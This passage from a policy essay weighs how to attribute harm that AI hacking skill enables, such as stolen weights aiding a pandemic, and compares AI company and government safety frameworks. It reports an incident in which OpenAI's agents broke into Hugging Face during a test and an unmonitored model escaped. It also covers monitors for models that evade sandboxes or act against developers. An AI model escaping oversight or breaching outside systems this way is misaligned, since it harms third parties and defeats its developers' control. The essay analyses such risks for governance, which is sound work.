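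*Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014) gives the formula for converting the Fussell-Vesely score (FV) into another score, risk reduction worth, as 1/(1 − FV). If the attributable fractions in the example are used in place of FV, cyber scores 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5, and biology scores 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, so removing cyber would cut the risk to a fifth and removing biology would cut it to a tenth.

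Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommend risk reduction worth for deciding what to improve. For deciding what to keep reliable, they define risk achievement worth, which is how many times larger the risk would be if a safeguard failed. If developers protected their weights so well that nobody stole them, the risk in the example would be 2, and better security would not reduce it. If that security failed, the risk would rise to 10, so its risk achievement worth is 5. A government that looked only at possible improvements might cut the budget for that security.

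Removal figures can also be too low. Suppose a group could use a stolen model or a freely downloadable one, and either or both would raise the risk from 1 to 10. Stopping the theft alone would not lower the risk, because the group would download the other model. Withdrawing the downloadable model alone would not lower it either, but doing both would lower it by 9. The objection that open-weight models make theft unimportant relies on this arithmetic. It is right about preventing theft alone, but it doesn't follow that neither source of the model matters. The example also shows that Krieger goes too far in writing that the fractions for several causes must add up to more than 100 percent, since here they add up to zero.

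*Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, makes the same point about nuclear plants, that a group of parts can matter even when no single part does. The committee also considered the cut-offs for calling a part important somewhat arbitrary, because they varied between applications and nobody knew how they related to the risk of an accident. It preferred to calculate how each possible decision would change the chance of an accident, and to use importance scores only where that was too difficult. A government could do the same in the example, where doing nothing leaves a risk of 10, fixing cyber leaves 2, fixing biology leaves 1, and fixing both also leaves 1. Those four numbers and the cost of each option are enough to make the decision without charging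 either cause with the harm.

### Ord's existential risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, used the same kind of figure for much larger dangers in *The Precipice* (2020). An existential risk threatens humanity's survival or long-term potential. Ord defines an existential risk factor as anything that raises the probability of such a catastrophe, and an existential security factor as anything that lowers it, according to the EA Forum's *existential risk factor*. A risk factor need not be able to destroy humanity on its own.

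In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord explains how to measure a risk factor. People usually divide the total risk into separate threats, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics, but they can also ask how far the total would fall if, for example, war between great powers were ruled out. Ord guesses that this would remove about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century. He puts the total at one in six, so ruling out such a war would lower it by about one in 60. That is much more than the risk from asteroids, even though he classes war between great powers as a risk factor and not as an existential risk itself. He adds that these figures "don't have to add to one", because removing one factor changes how much removing the next would achieve.

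By this definition, AI cyber capability could be an existential risk factor, but Ord's scale leaves out most of the harm in question. A pandemic that killed 10 million people would be one of the worst events in modern history, but almost certainly not an existential catastrophe. His method works equally well for smaller disasters, but his numbers apply only to existential risk.

Ord is skeptical that combinations of disasters contribute much. If two unrelated disasters each have a one in 100 chance, the chance of both is one in 10,000. He thinks a risk factor is most likely to matter by raising one of the largest risks somewhat, for instance by a tenth. This is a good argument against scenarios in which a cyberattack and an unrelated pandemic coincide, but a weaker one against theft of AI model weights, where the theft is part of what makes the pandemic possible. Even there, the size of cyber's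 contribution depends mainly on how dangerous the biological step already is.

Ord also calls the idea of security factors dangerous, because almost anything worthwhile could count as one, and people might use it to justify work they already wanted to do. Companies that sell ordinary antivirus software could claim to be preventing pandemics. His safeguard is to compare the amounts of risk involved, since a percentage point means the same whether it comes from a threat or a factor. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four members of a training programme, questions whether this is enough, arguing that the book offers several ways of ranking risks without a rule for combining them, so people can choose the one that suits their case. A partial answer is to decide which figure a decision needs before anyone calculates it.

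### Dividing responsibility

Shares that add up are useful when several parties have to split something, such as the cost of a safeguard that protects them all. Sempere (2019), who admits to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship", argues in *Shapley values* that they are also better for dividing credit. The usual measure of someone's impact is the value of the world with them minus its value without them. By that measure, if four organisations were all necessary to stop a theft that would have led to a pandemic, each could claim to have prevented the entire pandemic. EA Forum's *Shapley values* lists three advantages of dividing credit into shares instead: the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and the order in which people join doesn't matter.

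Shapley shares add up to 100 percent of the excess by design, which is close to what Krieger warns against. The danger is that someone will read a share as a forecast of how much of the excess would disappear without that cause. Cyber's share is 4 out of 9, or 44 percent, but removing cyber capability would eliminate 8 out of 9, or 89 percent. The shares are harmless as long as people use them only to divide responsibility for the excess.

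The shares also depend on how someone lists the causes. If cyber capability is split into breaking into a developer's network and copying the weights out unnoticed, and a thief needs both, there are three causes instead of two, although the facts are the same. The 8 units that needed two causes now need three, so each cause gets a third of them, or about 2.7. The two parts of cyber together get 5.3, up from 4, and biology's share falls from 5 to 3.7, which makes cyber look like the larger cause.

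If biology is instead split into designing a virus and growing it, and both are necessary, the two parts together get 6.3 and cyber falls to 2.7. Cyber's share of the excess can therefore be anywhere from 30 to 59 percent, depending only on how the causes are listed. Merging causes reverses the shift, so an organisation that wanted a smaller share could ask to be counted as one cause with its suppliers. Removal figures are more stable, because stopping either half of the theft still saves 8, although the two figures should not be added together.

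One remedy is to agree on the main groups, divide the excess among them, and then divide each group's share among its members. Cyber would keep its 4, and its two parts would get 2 each. This works, but someone has to choose the groups, and there is no neutral way to do so.

A Shapley share also requires the risk for every combination of causes. The removal figure for cyber requires only the risk now and the risk without cyber, and even those are mostly guesses. The share adds the risk in a world with cyber capability but no biological capability, which nobody will ever observe. The calculation also ignores intent. A thief and the developer whose server the thief broke into could get equal shares, though only the thief committed a crime. A regulator could start from the shares, but would have to adjust them for what each party knew and was supposed to do.

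### Why not charge electricity?

One objection to the removal method is that it gives high scores to so many causes that a high score for cyber is uninformative. Electricity would be responsible for nearly all the enabled harm in the world, because without it there would be no AI models, no networks to break into and no machines that make DNA. General reasoning ability would also score very highly, because a model that couldn't reason would be useless for both hacking and biology.

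The best reply is that a cause needs to be assigned a share of the harm only if someone can change it. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that an attributable fraction can't be interpreted properly until someone specifies the intervention that would achieve the reduction. She was writing after a public dispute over how many deaths to attribute to obesity, and thought that better data and statistics alone could not solve the problem. Phenylketonuria supports this reply. Its cause is entirely genetic and entirely environmental, because both factors are needed, but doctors prevent the disability by changing the patient's diet because that is the part they can change.

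The removal figure for electricity, meaning the harm that would be prevented by removing it, is accurate but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Nobody proposes to stop hackers by switching off the power, and doing so would kill far more people than it saved. The figure is worth calculating for protecting model weights, screening DNA orders and limiting access to a model's strongest cyber skills, because particular people could do each of these this year.

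The reply is weaker for general reasoning, because a developer can decide not to train or release a more capable model. If better reasoning improves both hacking and biology, that decision changes both causes at once. In the example, the risk rises from 1 to 10 when the model arrives. The full increase of 9 is due to the decision to release it, so there is nothing to divide between cyber and biology. Adding a third row for general reasoning would count the same harm again, but leaving it out would hide the one choice that affects both.

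## Do company and government rules count enabled harm?

Company and government rules count some enabled harm, but rarely under cyber. They mostly treat model theft as a security matter, or as part of the danger from biological weapons. None of the main rules mentions a break-in at a biological laboratory. Only OpenAI's framework lists military systems among an AI hacker's possible targets, and it does so in half a sentence.

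OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy for its most dangerous models, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI complies with the law. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has been in force since January 2026.

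The company policies set capability thresholds rather than giving cyber a score. A threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has to add safeguards. A company can therefore count enabled harm in its definition of severe harm, or among the consequences it gives as its reason for a threshold. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Rule | Harm that counts as severe | Theft of a model | Break-in at a laboratory | Nuclear command systems |
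|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Under cyber, and in security controls for every tracked category | Not named | Under cyber, as "military" systems |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Separate security chapter | Not named, but CBRN includes accidents | Not named, but cyber includes "critical systems" |
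| Anthropic | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars (2023 version) | Mainly under biological and chemical weapons | Not named | Not named |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe", with no figure | Security levels attached to each threshold | Not named | Not named |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | Separate security commitment | Not named, but CBRN includes accidents | Not named, but cyber includes critical systems |
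| California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in one incident | An incident only if somebody is hurt | Not named | Only if an AI attacks without human oversight |

### How bad is severe?

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for financial damage than the threshold in OpenAI's other document. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The lower figures in the other document follow California's law.

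No cyberattack on record has reached the higher bar. NotPetya caused about $10 billion in losses, which would be ten times the lower bar if companies' lost business during the attack counts as a loss of property. OpenAI nevertheless tracks cyber under the higher bar, and its stated reasons include both the possibility of much worse attacks than any so far and harm that goes beyond the attack itself.

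Both definitions cover indirect as well as direct damage. Thousands of deaths in a pandemic that began with a stolen model would be severe harm under either one. The legal document's wording is especially broad, because it covers the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the deaths, and it applies to a model's development, storage, use or deployment. This includes the theft of weights, since they are in storage on a developer's server.

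Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, used figures like those in OpenAI's framework, but for devastation that an AI model directly caused. "Directly" evidently included harm that people caused with a model's help, since Anthropic's main example of misuse was terrorists or states using a model to make a biological weapon.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold comes closest to the formula for added harm. A model reaches it by helping attackers with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This combines a change in probability with severity, and it doesn't require the harm to be direct. But DeepMind hasn't put a number on "severe" or published an estimate of the expected harm, so outsiders can't tell whether it counts a pandemic that started with a hack.

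Every company following the EU Code must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control over AI, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks, and one feature the Code lists for them to consider is whether a risk can cascade by triggering others. This fairly describes enabled harm. It helps a company decide what to assess, but doesn't settle which category the harm should go in.

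### What OpenAI thinks hacking could lead to

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has High cyber capability if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI is concerned that such a model could multiply the attacks that already happen, which is direct damage. It is also concerned that a model able to get around the company's sandboxes (sealed environments for running software) or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks".

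"All other risks" includes biological weapons, so this is the broadest statement of enabled harm in any of these rules. But the danger arises only when combined with long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without a person directing it. OpenAI has no threshold for long-range autonomy because it is a Research Category, one of the areas the company studies but does not yet formally track. The intruder in this passage is OpenAI's own model, not a thief.

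In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The company had focused its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on its main training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). High cyber capability is supposed to trigger safeguards against a model acting on its own, but only for "large-scale internal deployment", and it isn't clear that a test counts.

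OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next threshold, Critical. It warns that a model at this level could lead to catastrophe through "hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure". These targets roughly match the three enabling routes. Military systems would include nuclear command, industrial systems might include the controls that keep a pathogen inside a laboratory, and OpenAI's infrastructure holds its model weights.

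OpenAI writes nothing more about them. It doesn't explain how the hack would lead to the catastrophe, and it gives no probability or death toll, whereas for Critical biological capability it mentions "millions of deaths". A reader can't tell whether the cyber catastrophe it has in mind is a long power cut or a nuclear war.

The cyber tiers in OpenAI's legal document don't mention consequences at all. The top tier of three repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word but omits the sentence about military systems. The middle tier resembles the High threshold but omits the sentence about all other risks. OpenAI says that the tiers incorporate risk estimates, but it hasn't published them. The company probably hasn't changed its mind, since it said when it released the document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI (2026)). But someone who read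 only this document, which was written for regulators, would learn what a model can do but not where a break-in might lead.

### Why nuclear risk has no threshold

OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear weapons. In April 2025 it made them a Research Category, covering models that could help someone develop or access a nuclear threat without detection. It explained that the necessary knowledge is classified, bomb material is hard to get, and nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

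OpenAI also wrote that nuclear risks are likely to be of "substantially greater severity". Despite this, it gave nuclear risk a lower status, mainly because it couldn't measure it. The risk of an attack on nuclear command would also be hard to measure, because the networks are secret too.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The harm has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new (out of reach with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The theft of a model that could help with a biological weapon would meet most of these, since it could plausibly lead to mass death and nobody can recall a stolen copy. It fails the measurability criterion because OpenAI requires tests that "closely track" the potential for the harm, and no test covers what a thief does with the weights.

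This criterion is sensible for a company deciding whether to release a model. It also means that the more steps there are between a hack and a catastrophe, the less likely the catastrophe is to have a threshold, however many people it would kill.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its own, milder announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promised to "evolve" the framework to cover monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security throughout training and deployment. The announcement did not mention the severity figures or the categories.

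No new version seems to have appeared by the start of December. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, it still linked to the April 2025 update. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, the company was still working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's current practices, including no live internet access while it trains its leading models and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

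The delay matters because OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, and promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. Astra reached that level before any update. OpenAI paused a good deal of work, including two weeks of training on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, but other work on Astra continued under stricter controls. The company could argue that these controls are the safeguards it had promised to specify. It has described them in a series of posts, so outsiders have to work out which parts are binding.

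OpenAI's new practices do more about enabled harm than its definitions require. Its monitors now look for data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, and staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the models it watches. When it first suspected that Astra was at the Critical level, OpenAI said it had also strengthened the protection of the model's weights. It evidently sees a connection between a model's hacking skill and the danger of theft, though the cyber tiers in its legal document don't mention one.

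### Which danger is the reason for guarding the weights?

All six rules cover the security of model weights, but for different reasons, so they count the harm from a theft in different places.

Anthropic ties stronger security for model weights mainly to biological and chemical weapons. Under the 2025 versions of its policy, a model needed this security if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make such weapons, or if it could do the work of a junior AI researcher. The stronger standard was meant to stop criminal gangs and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state hackers who specifically target the company. Anthropic first applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because the company couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold.

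Those versions had no threshold for hacking skill. Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability it was still investigating, so a model could have become an expert hacker without triggering stronger protection for its weights. The February 2026 rewrite kept the emphasis on chemical and biological weapons, alongside sabotage by the AI itself and automated AI research.

Charging theft to biology leaves out the further break-ins that a stolen model is more likely to lead to first.

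Google DeepMind recommends security levels that roughly follow RAND's. In the September 2025 version of its recommendations, models that reach the thresholds for CBRN weapons or cyber need protection at about RAND's second level, while models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research need the third or fourth. DeepMind is therefore most worried about thieves using a stolen model to build better ones. It presents these levels as a minimum for the whole industry, and its own protection may be stronger. Even so, RAND's second level is an odd recommendation for models with dangerous biological skills, because well-funded terrorist groups could be expected to beat it.

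OpenAI requires its security controls for High capability in any of the three categories it tracks: biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement. This is the simplest approach, because no one has to decide which danger a theft belongs to. Its weakness is that the controls are a long list of good practices, such as outside audits, limited access and staff on call around the clock, and OpenAI doesn't say which kind of attacker they should be able to stop.

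The EU Code has a separate security commitment that covers outside thieves and insiders. It exempts any model less capable than one that anybody can download, which reflects the objection that theft matters little when a more capable model is already public. The Code also treats a serious security breach, including the copying of weights, as an incident in itself, and companies have five days to report it.

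California's law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights, but it counts theft of the weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Suppose a group copied a model in March and released a pathogen made with its help the following year. The EU Code would require the developer to report the theft in March, when it had only raised the probability of catastrophe. Under that part of California's definition, the theft would become an incident only once people were ill, and investigators might then never connect the illness to the theft.

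### Laboratories and nuclear command

Neither the biological rules nor the cyber rules clearly cover a cyberattack on a laboratory. OpenAI tests whether a model can help with five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, and whether it can use tools such as online ordering of materials. A model reaches the Critical level for biology if, connected to the right equipment, it can make a biological threat without human help. These tests would detect a model that runs an automated laboratory with the owner's permission, but they aren't designed to detect one that hijacks a customer's account or tampers with somebody else's DNA order.

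The legal document and the EU Code define the CBRN category to include accidents as well as attacks, so a pathogen that escaped because a hacker had shut down the ventilation would fall under it. But OpenAI assigns its CBRN tiers by how much a model helps novices and experts make a weapon, so a model could become far better at disabling a building's controls and stay in the same biological tier.

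The rules cover attacks on nuclear command less well. California's law covers cyberattacks that an AI model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. That part of the law would apply if an autonomous agent strayed into a warning network and set off a war, but not if state hackers used the same model to do it deliberately, and a state is a much more likely intruder. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the US federal government, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used only for military or national security purposes. Company rules and AI laws are probably the wrong way to address this risk anyway. Acton proposes that heads of government should personally approve intrusions into nuclear systems, a rule aimed at the people who would order them.

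### Severity without probability

SaferAI, the organisation behind the nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime, graded twelve companies' frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52 percent.

Almost no company defined a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning the highest probability it would accept for a harm of a given severity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, puts figures on severe harm but not on how probable that harm may be. If a company set a tolerance of, hypothetically, a one in 10,000 chance per year of a thousand deaths, assessors could at least ask whether the enabling routes used up part of it.

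OpenAI now says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from CBRN, cyber and loss of control, but it publishes no estimates. The EU Code also asks companies to estimate both, but accepts words instead of numbers, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. These words can hide the comparison that matters for enabled harm, because an event that kills 10 million people and one that kills 1,000 might both be "high", and chances of one in 100 and one in a million might both be "unlikely".

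The grades should be read with some caution. SaferAI judged what companies had written rather than how safely they behave, and because it specialises in quantifying risk, it was always going to mark down companies that don't quantify it. The companies can reasonably reply that estimates of enabled harm rest on a few guesses, and that a published tolerance would tempt staff to choose guesses that meet it. That is a better reason to publish ranges and the assumptions behind them than to publish nothing.

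### Compared with what?

The rules also differ in what they compare a model with. For biology, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, before today's chatbots existed. This is a strict comparison because it counts everything AI has added since then as the new model's help, including what older models could already do.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The rationale is that the danger already exists. OpenAI must publicly announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

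In February 2026, Anthropic reasoned in a similar way when it dropped its commitment to pause training. It wrote in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "that could result in a world that is less safe", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This argument uses the same subtraction as the formula for added harm, and the arithmetic is correct. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, so each could find that its own model adds almost no harm, even if all the models together add a great deal.

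### Stein-Perlman's objections

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, assessed the 2025 framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). He called it clearly better than the old one but "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially for the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. He liked how it connected tests to safeguards, but noted that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

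He was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially the cyber one, because cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against a misbehaving model. If OpenAI sets that threshold too high, or its tests miss a model that has crossed it, protection against a model that works around its controls will come late, regardless of the model's other capabilities. The Research Category for long-range autonomy slightly weakens this concern, since OpenAI's potential response there is a report on such safeguards for any model that is High in any category.

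Stein-Perlman also complained that the framework says hardly anything about the tests themselves, and he considered the tests in OpenAI's published model reports mixed in quality. His other objection was that OpenAI hadn't worked out how to respond to Critical capability. That objection has held up best, because sixteen months later OpenAI could not rule out that one of its models was Critical and was still deciding what the level required.

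### The case for keeping the categories apart

The best argument for separate categories is that a company can test each one and put somebody in charge of it. Hacking and virology tests need different experts, equipment and pass marks. OpenAI used this reasoning in 2025 when it broke up its Model Autonomy category and made AI self-improvement a separate one, partly because its tests were distinct from those for long-range autonomy.

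Separate categories also make it clearer what to do when a model crosses a threshold. High biological capability calls for filters on dangerous biology questions, while High cyber capability calls for better cyber defences and limits on what the model can do inside the company. If pandemics that begin with a stolen model counted toward the cyber threshold, the cyber rating would rise whenever the model learned more virology, even if its hacking ability had not changed. The cyber team would then be responsible for a rating it could not test or lower.

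A company could keep its categories and still document the paths that cross them. Under OpenAI's framework, staff already have to prepare a report for each release that identifies how severe harm could occur and matches safeguards to each path. That report could include a path that begins with a hack and ends with a biological virus. The Safety Advisory Group, the committee of OpenAI staff that reviews these reports, also approves the threat models for every category, so it could notice a path that two teams have each left to the other.

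Rules that count enabled harm are least needed for model theft, because every developer has a security team whose job is to prevent it. They are needed more for a hijacked cloud laboratory or a tampered DNA order, because the biology team doesn't test hacking, the cyber team doesn't test biology, and the developer isn't responsible for protecting the targeted laboratory.
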